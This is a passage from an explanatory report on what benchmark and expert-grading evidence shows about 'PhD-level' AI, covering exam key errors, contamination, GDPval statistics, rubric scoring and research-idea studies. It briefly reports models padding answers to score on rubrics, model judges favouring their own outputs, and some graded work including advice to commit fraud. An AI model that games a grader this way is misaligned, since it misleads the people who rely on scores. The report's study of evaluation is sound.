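The exam also has errors in its official answers. FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used its own AI agent to search the literature and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published research directly contradicts 29% of the official answers, give or take four points. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second.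 FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably neither a gas nor noble.

FutureHouse blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers then ran their own review, in which experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions and about 15% of the public questions overall. The makers pointed out that experts often disagree about very hard questions, so some of the disputed official answers may be right. Even at the lower estimate, a chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly might score only 82%, which makes a high score in chemistry hard to interpret.

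Filtering questions against models probably made this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models get 80% of the sound questions right but match only 5% of the wrong answers. After rejecting every question where the models match the official answer, the sound questions that remain make up 19% of all submissions (0.95 × 0.20) and the flawed ones 4.75% (0.05 × 0.95), so the flawed share has grown from 5% to 20%. To the filter, a question with a wrong answer looks the same as one that is too hard for AI, and only careful human review can tell them apart.

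### Real doctoral exams

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are tests for AI models. Researchers have also given models some of the exams that universities use to decide who may begin or continue a doctorate.

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, tested four models in October 2025 on the 2024 and 2025 national exams in electrical and computer engineering. They removed seven ambiguous questions and gave the models the other 433, all multiple-choice with four options, in both Persian and English.

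| Model | All questions (95% interval) | Text only | With a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% (76.6–83.1) | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% (74.8–81.9) | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4 | 71.7% (67.9–75.4) | 82.1% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% (67.4–74.9) | 82.8% | 53.5% |

The four models scored almost the same on questions without figures, but their scores differed on questions that required reading circuit diagrams and waveforms. An engineer who can't read circuit diagrams reliably would struggle in a doctorate. Newer models may have closed this gap.

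Their answers were also less stable than their average scores, so a model that scores 80% twice may not get the same questions right both times. Each model did about equally well in the two languages, but it got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of this difference may be random variation rather than an effect of language.

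Scores on the exam are weak evidence of doctoral ability, though. The exam selects people who haven't started a doctorate, and the study compares the models with the answer key and each other, not with the applicants. The researchers also ran the models through Perplexity, a search service, without switching off its web access, so the models may have looked up some answers.

A smaller study at Columbia Business School used questions closer to those doctoral students face. Many American doctoral programmes make students pass a qualifying exam after their courses and before they can go on to research. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (Kumar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses eight problems from past exams in operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as how much stock to order or how many servers a queue needs. Students must write out their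 analysis, so guessing doesn't help. The school keeps the problems and solutions private, so the models had probably never seen them.

Human graders gave OpenAI's o3-mini 95.8%, o1 94.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.6%, against a pass mark of 60%. The researchers did not have the students' score distribution, but they report that some students regularly score around or below the pass mark. The models' answers mostly took the right approach and lost points for skipped calculations or proof steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models are at least on par with PhD candidates in the field. That seems fair for this kind of written problem, although eight problems is a small sample and the students' average might be well above 60%.

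The same researchers then tested five models on a more practical task, writing programs for six problems from a standard library, such as matching chess players of similar strength without making them wait too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the three on the exam, did best, finding near-optimal solutions to five of the six. o1 sometimes failed to produce a numerical solution. On a problem about ordering from two suppliers, o1 and GPT-4o mishandled how orders arrive and got absurd costs.

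This is a direct but very small test of how well exam results predict performance on practical work. The same researchers ran both the exam and the practical problems, in one narrow field, and the models ranked differently on the two. These models are old, and current ones write far better code, but the reversal should still make people cautious about inferring practical skill from an exam score.

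### When the experts get questions in their own specialism

A chemist can get a GPQA chemistry question wrong because it concerns a different branch of chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio and its collaborators released in April 2025, handled this problem better than most benchmarks by matching the questions to each expert's areas of expertise. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work in virology. The experts, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when compared with each on the questions that expert had answered.

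Virologists score only 22% on questions in their own specialism, partly because the format requires them to pick out every correct statement in a list. An answer that is mostly right scores zero. The questions also draw on practical experience that people in different laboratories may not share. A low human score is easy for a model to beat, and it may mean that the experts don't all agree on the answers. Still, testing virologists in their own specialism makes the comparison fairer than giving any biologist any biology question, and the model clearly outscored them.

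Safety bodies make such comparisons because they want to know whether a model could give an unskilled person help that used to require an expert. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A model that gives better laboratory advice than most virologists may be dangerous even if it could never finish a virology doctorate, so an alarming score on a safety test is no evidence that the model could do a virologist's research.

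### Leaked questions, wrong answers and lucky guesses

These scores might partly reflect things other than expertise. The most familiar concern is contamination, meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. GPQA has been public for three years, so models may have been trained on it, which could raise their scores just as seeing an exam paper beforehand would raise a student's.

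In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried to measure the effect on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They used three methods to study six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

First, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They estimate that this exposure adds three to five points to a score, depending on the subject. But they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

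Next, they reworded 100 questions to describe the key people or things without naming them. Someone who knows the subject should do about as well as before. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. The researchers' breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points, which does not match. Two models lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o lost none. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing. This is implausibly low for such a capable model and suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or read its answers.

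Finally, they hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked the models to fill it in. By this measure, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions, which is surely too high because a good reader can often guess a missing word from context. A hidden wrong option is harder to guess word for word, and the models reproduced it exactly 14% of the time on average.

The study gives good evidence that models have seen many MMLU questions, but much weaker evidence of how many points they gain from this. The effect on GPQA could be larger or smaller. If it were about ten points, the best models would still be about 15 points ahead of OpenAI's experts. Contamination also can't easily explain the high scores on Columbia's private exam.

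Wrong answer keys, by contrast, usually lower good models' scores. The experts' agreement on GPQA implies that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, and the true share is probably near the top of that range. The current leader's score of 95% fits this, because if many of the key's answers were wrong, a model would be unlikely to match them by chance.

A model can match some wrong answer keys by more than luck. One GPQA physics question misuses a technical term and has a mistake in the formula given as the correct answer. The first expert to check it made a careless mistake but afterwards agreed with the official answer, and a physicist who later wrote to the team could also tell which option was meant to be correct. A model that gets such a question right may have inferred which answer the question writer intended. Near the top of the score range on a flawed test, higher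 scores may partly reflect this skill. Wrong keys can also distort comparisons between models. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that benchmark flaws can promote weak models and penalise better ones.

Multiple-choice questions let models and people score points by guessing. If someone either knows the answer or guesses blindly among four options, the share of answers they actually know is

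k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

where s is the score. This turns o1's 78% into 71% and the experts' 69.7% into 60%, so guessing made o1's lead look smaller than it was. The non-experts' 34% falls to 12%. Blind guessing is only part of the problem, because a candidate may also rule out options that can't be right without being able to derive the answer. One expert noted that this would work on the same physics question. People can use this shortcut as well, so it doesn't obviously favour the models, but it does make multiple-choice exams a poorer guide to work in which nobody supplies the options.

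Strict marking can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI found that some models scored below random guessing because they did not give their answers in the required format.

Most people who read a benchmark score have no time to check all this. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an auditing initiative meant to give people consistent information about quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new batch: one benchmark was "Verified", three were "Flawed" and four had too little information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common flawed ones are, but the results fit Bean and colleagues' finding that benchmark papers rarely show that a test measures what it should.

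### What exams can support

Exams can fully support only the first of the four readings of "PhD-level", that a model answers the questions a PhD holder can answer. That claim is now true by a wide margin for GPQA's type of question. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham sensibly interpreted a high score as meaning that the model will probably solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, even one that needs an expert in that field. He said the benchmark was never going to show how much that helps a working scientist.

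Exam results partly support the reading of "PhD-level" as able to do set work, such as a data analysis or a legal memo. An expert doing such work needs the knowledge that exams test, so a model that failed GPQA would be a poor candidate for scientific work. But passing is not enough, as o1's failures on Columbia's practical problems show. The work also requires finding out what the client wants, dealing with missing information and noticing when a result makes no sense, and exam questions usually leave those difficulties out. OpenAI's later FrontierScience benchmark goes somewhat beyond this format by including research-style tasks that graders mark against a list of criteria.

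Exams are very weak evidence that a model can do independent research, because someone else has already chosen the questions and knows the answers.

Models can answer hard questions in more subjects than any person could, which is probably their most superhuman ability. But the experts' scores come from people answering in their own fields, and nobody has compared models with specialists in most of the subjects that Humanity's Last Exam covers. Reliability also depends on consistent answers and confidence that matches accuracy, as well as a high average score. Models tested on the Iranian exam often changed their answers between two versions of the same question, and the first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam tended to be very confident when they were wrong. A chemist who gets 80% of the answers right and knows which ones are doubtful may be more useful than a model that gets 90% right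 and is equally confident in every answer.

Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski gave a good reason to be cautious about drawing broader conclusions from exam scores. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be able to answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than there were when models were scoring around 50%. Burnham replied that people have always expected too much of benchmarks, and that the enormous investment in AI since then suggests the scores were a sign of something important. Both may be right, because the models had learned to answer very hard science questions, but answering such questions turned out to be a smaller part of expert work than many people had assumed.

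## Blind comparisons and rubric scores given by experts

Most professional work has no answer key. Two lawyers can write different memos on the same facts and both do it well, so a computer can't mark a memo the way it marks a GPQA answer. Researchers usually ask experts to judge whether a model's work on a set task is as good as another expert's.

Experts grade models' work in two ways. In a blind comparison, the grader sees a person's work and a model's work on the same task, without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In rubric grading, the grader checks an answer against a list of criteria, often weighted by importance, and adds up the points. A blind comparison measures the model against a person directly, while a rubric score does so only if someone also grades people's answers.

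### How GDPval works

The best-known blind comparison is GDPval, which OpenAI launched in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose about five occupations with the highest total wages, including only those for which GPT-4o classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. This produced 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors, social workers and concierges. Few of them require a doctorate, so GDPval tests professional work in general.

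For each occupation, the team then recruited people with at least four years' experience, and 14 years on average. It accepted about one applicant in ten. These experts wrote tasks based on work they had done, such as a sales presentation or a manufacturing diagram, and supplied the reference files and their own finished version. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220. Each task in the subset took an expert nearly seven hours on average.

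Other experts from the same occupation graded the work, spending more than an hour on the average comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

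### What ties do to the headline

That 47.6% is a win-or-tie rate. If W, T and L are the numbers of comparisons that the model wins, ties and loses, then

win-or-tie rate = (W + T) / (W + T + L)

Suppose that graders prefer the model's work in 35% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 50% and call a tie in 15%. They prefer the human's work considerably more often, but the model's win-or-tie rate is 50%, which could be mistaken for equality. The human's win-or-tie rate is 65%. If the two were equal and 15% of comparisons were ties, each would have a rate of 57.5%. Counting each tie as half a win makes 50% the score for equality, and gives the model 42.5%.

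OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports enough detail to see how much this matters in practice.

| | Model preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Win-or-tie rate | Model preferred when graders could not call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 35% | 15% | 50% | 50% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
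| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

The win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins rose by only 14 points, and ties accounted for the rest. The improvement was still large, because the share of comparisons that the human won fell by half. The win-or-tie rate also hides a difference between the two versions of GPT-5.2, which were only 3 points apart even though the Pro version had 10 points more clear wins.

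The latest win-or-tie rates are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026): 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's table doesn't separate wins from ties, but this matters less at such high rates. The human's work beat GPT-5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than the human unless about 70% or more of all comparisons were ties.

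### Turning pairs into a ranking

A win-or-tie rate against people becomes less useful as models pull ahead, because two very different models may both beat the human nearly every time. Researchers can compare models with each other instead, and turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor i a strength s, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

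The strengths are the numbers that make the graders' actual choices most likely. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C in 60%, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should beat it in 69% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If graders prefer A to B for its layout and B to C for its accuracy, the prediction for A and C may be wrong.

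Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea in points:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the GDPval benchmark, called GDPval-AA. It gives two models the same task and, in the first version, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro choose the better result, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026, the company re-anchored the scale so that the human experts' work scores about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

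OpenAI has since switched to these ratings. Its July release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives 1,748 points to GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and includes no win-or-tie rate against professionals. The 12-point difference means the judge would prefer Fable 5 about 52% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Artificial Analysis' later *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with 1,866 points.

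A newer model doesn't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so the judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have done less work on each document.

GDPval-AA is better for comparing models with each other than with people. Taken literally, GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,748 points imply that its work would beat a human expert's 99% of the time, but the scores of two other models don't match OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5's 1,494 points imply that it beats the expert about 94% of the time, well above OpenAI's 84.9%, even though OpenAI's figure includes ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 962 points put it slightly below the human experts, but in OpenAI's table the experts beat it in only a third of comparisons. The two versions of the test give models different tools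 and may use different judges.

### Rubric scores

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took the other approach. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, collected 1,346 tasks from professionals and researchers in seven fields, including law, finance, education and engineering. One asks for a comparison of two American defence companies, with order books, profit margins and cash flow taken from their annual reports. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints. A model drafted them from the expert's own reference answer, and experts then revised them and gave each a weight from 1 to 10. The score is

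S = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

where x_i is 1 if the answer meets checkpoint i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight.

On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 66.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 64.8%. The score, which Liu and colleagues call a "success rate", is the weighted share of checkpoints that the answers met, not the share of tasks completed. A legal memo that meets two thirds of its checkpoints might be a good first draft, or it might be useless because it misses the point that decides the case.

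The paper also concludes that there is an "expert-gap" between models and people, but it gives no scores for people, so its results can't show one. All 14 models in the results scored lowest in engineering and applied sciences. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 43% there and 85% in finance. Models may be worse at engineering, or the engineers may have set harder tasks and written stricter checkpoints. Grading some engineers' answers to the same tasks would settle it. Choosing tasks that current models found hard also lowers the scores, as it does in Humanity's Last Exam.

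FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark for scientific reasoning, sets tasks closer to what a person with a PhD does. *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes its two tracks. The Olympiad track has 100 short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. The Research track has 60 tasks written by doctoral students, postdocs and professors, each meant to resemble a step in a real research project. Answers on this track are graded with a 10-point rubric and need at least 7 points to pass.

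At launch in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. This fits the idea that models are much better at exams than at research, but the pass mark may exaggerate the gap. A research answer needs 7 points to pass, so a model that earned 6 on every task would score 0%. For the same reason, 25% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 could do a quarter of the work. OpenAI also discarded some questions that its own models could answer, and gave no scores for scientists on either track.

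The rubrics can also be narrower than the questions. One chemistry task asks how to modify a phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped molecule, and to explain "the synthetic methodology that enables these modifications". To earn full marks on one item, the answer has to describe a particular route that uses thiolates and explain how the size of the positive ions affects it. A chemist who described a different workable route would lose the point, because that item, like an answer key, accepts only one route.

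OpenAI left FrontierScience out of its results tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so those tables don't show whether the gap has closed. Other tests suggest that a similar gap remains. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond but 37% on GeneBench Pro, which consists of long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology. These benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

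### How often experts agree

If two experts often disagree about which piece of work is better, a single expert's verdict is weak evidence. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree, but people who choose at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

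On GDPval, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less suited to a scale of loss, tie and win, though versions of kappa exist for ordered scales. Under GDPval's scoring rule, two graders who gave losses, ties and wins at the same rates would agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so kappa can be at most (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.42, which most researchers would call moderate.

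OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. If chance alone gives 50%, the automatic grader was 16 points above chance and the humans were 21, so its margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than theirs.

Disagreement of this kind does less damage to an average than to a single verdict. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that graders make independent mistakes. Two graders who each pick the better one with probability q agree with probability

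q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 71%, q, the graders' accuracy, must be about 82%. Over 1,980 comparisons, many of the mistakes cancel out, but the rest pull the result towards 50%. If graders were this accurate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, its 61% win rate without ties would mean that its work was really better in about 67% of pairs. However, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that graders share. If they all like attractive slides too much, they'll agree and all be wrong.

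### When models do the appraising

A team at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg compared models with experts at judging other people's papers, which is part of research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) uses 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts from a group of seven read each paper and answered questions about its relevance, reliability and strength of evidence. Four models from 2025 answered the same questions.

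The researchers then added each model to the panel as a fourth rater, to see whether agreement fell. Agreement didn't change with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano, but it fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly because their ratings were too lenient. For example, one paper only linked changes in mouse populations to breast cancer rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it as supporting eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it as supporting all ten.

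The team concludes that the two GPT-5 models were "indistinguishable from domain experts" on these structured tasks. This is fairly convincing for GPT-5, although a test on 24 papers could miss a moderate difference. But GPT-5 Nano also passed, even though it had misread some of the papers. Seven of its 75 written answers contained errors, such as a false claim that a study lacked proper controls, while GPT-5's answers had none. Since the measure can't separate these two models, it tests whether a model answers like an expert and is much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

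The experts also agreed with each other less than it seems. At least two of the three chose the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but three people choosing at random would do so 78% of the time with three options and every time with two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for larger panels, was just 0.34. The team set alpha aside because a single different response could change it a lot, and designed its own measures.

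A human evaluator found 13 contradictions in the papers, such as numbers that didn't match. GPT-5 found only one of them when it read the full papers, but 12 when it saw just the relevant passages. So it could recognise a contradiction but usually failed to notice one in a long text. Newer models are much better at finding details in long documents, and may now notice more contradictions.

GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, and reported two others that it had made up or misread. When the researchers asked which features of a study's method mattered most, the experts didn't contradict each other, but each tended to notice things that the others left out. In any expert rating, a grader may approve work with a serious error in a part of the subject that they know less well. GDPval matches graders to tasks by occupation, but an occupation such as law covers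 many specialities. Neither study measured how many more errors graders miss outside their own speciality.

### Length, polish and model graders

Graders may also prefer work that looks better. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI gave it a long set of extra instructions. These told the model to convert its documents into images and inspect them, avoid unusual characters and cut unnecessary words. They contained no professional knowledge, although they did tell the model to check that it had done what the task asked.

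Not all of this is bias, since GPT-5 had been putting black squares in more than half of its PDFs, and a client would object to that too. But a grader can see a bad layout in seconds, while finding a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet may take an hour, so polish probably influences quick verdicts more than it should. One remedy is to grade presentation separately. AA-Briefcase, another test of office work (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has separate scores for meeting the rubric, for analysis and for presentation, although its headline rating combines them.

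Rubrics have a similar problem with length. Under XpertBench's formula, an answer gains points for each checkpoint it meets and loses none for irrelevant material unless a checkpoint forbids it. A model can therefore raise its score by mentioning everything that might be on the list. OpenAI now labels its scores on the health benchmark HealthBench Professional as "length-adjusted", which suggests that longer answers had an advantage.

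Using models as graders could add another bias. Experts wrote the rubrics for XpertBench and FrontierScience, but models applied them, because having experts read every answer would cost too much. The judge in XpertBench was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given one expert-graded answer as an example. Liu and colleagues measured its reliability as the rate of agreement with experts minus the rate of disagreement, and got 52%. If every case counted as either agreement or disagreement, the judge agreed with the experts 76% of the time.

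Models used as graders may favour their own writing. GDPval's automatic grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when grading capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models prefer their own responses. But Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself last of the 14 models on XpertBench, and when Gemini 3 Pro judged GDPval-AA, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places. Favouritism doesn't seem strong enough to outweigh large differences in quality.

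Weaknesses that models share may be a bigger problem than favouritism. In the Johannesburg study, the four models agreed with each other more than the experts did and tended to leave out the same things. A model judge may therefore overlook an error for the same reason that another model made it.

Blinding is also imperfect, because a model's style can reveal which model did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A GDPval grader who recognised a model might have rated its work higher or lower as a result, and nobody knows which was more common.

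### One submission and no consequences

GDPval's graders receive finished work and can't ask the model why it chose a method or what it would do if an assumption were false. The model can't ask questions either, and rarely needs to, because the task description contains the full context. GPT-5 did worse when the descriptions were cut to 42% of their original length on average, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

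No one uses the graded work afterwards, so a grader doesn't find out whether the client accepted the design or the forecast came true. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this by grading models on real freelance projects. Every loss also counts the same, however serious the errors. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is nearly 2% of all GPT-5's comparisons. The researchers did not rate the human work this way, so the human experts' rate of catastrophic errors is unknown.

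Checking also takes time, which limits what a high win rate is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

In the formula, M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the expert would need alone. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, but a review took 109 minutes and the model usually lost, so the expert would finish only 1.12 times faster. The same formula gives a speedup of at least 1.5 times for GPT-5.2 Thinking, based on its win-or-tie rate and OpenAI's statement that it was more than 11 times faster than experts.

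### What a panel's preference is worth

Universities and journals also rely on expert judgement to decide which theses deserve a doctorate and which papers deserve publication. Examiners and reviewers have no answer key, and they too disagree. In the Johannesburg study, three experts scored papers on numerical scales, and in 20% of cases all three gave different ratings. Anyone who rejects GDPval because its graders agree only 71% of the time would have to be equally doubtful about much of peer review.

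This is a good defence of using expert judgement, but GDPval's graders have less evidence to judge from than a thesis panel. Examiners can question the candidate and ask for revisions. Other researchers may later build on a published paper or fail to reproduce it. Similar checks are possible for AI. For example, researchers who asked experts to rate research ideas have also had some of the ideas carried out.

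There is strong evidence that when a task is clear, self-contained and done on a computer, the best models usually produce work that experienced professionals consider at least as good as a peer's. By December 2025, such professionals preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's work in 50% of comparisons and the human's in 29%, and later models have scored higher. Bias towards polished work could explain part of that lead, but extra formatting instructions raised GPT-5's score by only 5 points.

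The colleague reaches that verdict in an hour or two, on work that would take most of a day to redo, and can easily miss errors that only show up when someone redoes the analysis or relies on the result. The evidence for doctoral work is also weaker, because XpertBench and FrontierScience have no human scores for comparison. Someone else had also set the problem beforehand, as in an exam.

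## Expert judgement of research ideas and of the research that follows

Independent research includes choosing the problem, and a doctoral student can spend months on one before anyone knows whether it will yield useful results. Universities and funders therefore ask experts to rate proposals before the work begins. Researchers have also had experts rate AI models' proposals, then checked whether the ratings predicted how the work turned out. Other teams have had AI agents carry out whole projects.

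### Proposals from a model and from researchers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto of Stanford University published the first large comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in 2024. They recruited 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Each received $300 to write one proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing power.

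The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each of seven topics, it read related papers and produced 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. The model then ranked its own ideas. The team sent reviewers 49 human proposals, 49 model-written proposals that the model had ranked highest, and 49 model-written proposals that a team member had picked. Before review, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts then did no better than chance at identifying the human ones.

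Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty, the model's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The difference in novelty was statistically significant in all of the team's analyses. The experts also rated the model's ideas as more exciting and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility could be due to chance. The overall ratings, in the same order, were 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34.

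The study compared the model's ideas with typical ideas from the researchers, not their best ones. The 49 writers spent an average of five and a half hours on the task, and 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with this sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A similar calculation for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where reviewers read finished papers, gives 66%. Reviewers mostly rewarded ideas for how interesting they would be if they worked. The overall rating correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but very little with feasibility (0.10).

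### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas to find out which worked. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea from them, without knowing its source. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, using scales similar to the earlier ones.

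| Scale (1–10) | Human ideas: before → after | Change | Model's ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four scales, and ended up lower on every one. The final differences are not statistically significant when each project counts once. They are significant on every scale except novelty when each review counts separately, but that test overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of each paper are not independent.

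The written reviews help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work, and one noted that the rating was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, or that the experiments left out an obvious comparison.

Some of the model's proposals also called for more than researchers could practically deliver. One called for native speakers of many languages to rate the results, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. The same kind of substitution happened in six of the model's 24 projects and in none of the human ones. However, even when the team left those six out, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly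 more than scores for the human ideas.

Luck probably accounts for part of the fall as well. The 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the model's ideas in the earlier study had averaged about 5.5. If the first reviewers had been generous to those 24, a second set of ratings would tend to be lower whatever the experiments found. This could explain about half a point of the 1.88-point fall, but is unlikely to explain the rest.

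### How well a rating predicts the result

Average scores can fall even if the best proposals still become the best projects. To check whether they did, Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ideas' ratings before and after the work, where 0 means that the first rating doesn't help to predict the second. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement, it was 0.21 and −0.32, so the model proposals rated most exciting may have turned out a little worse than its others.

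These numbers are very uncertain. With 24 projects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.40 to be statistically significant, and with 19 it has to be beyond about ±0.46. Disagreement between reviewers also hides real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first ratings × reliability of second ratings)

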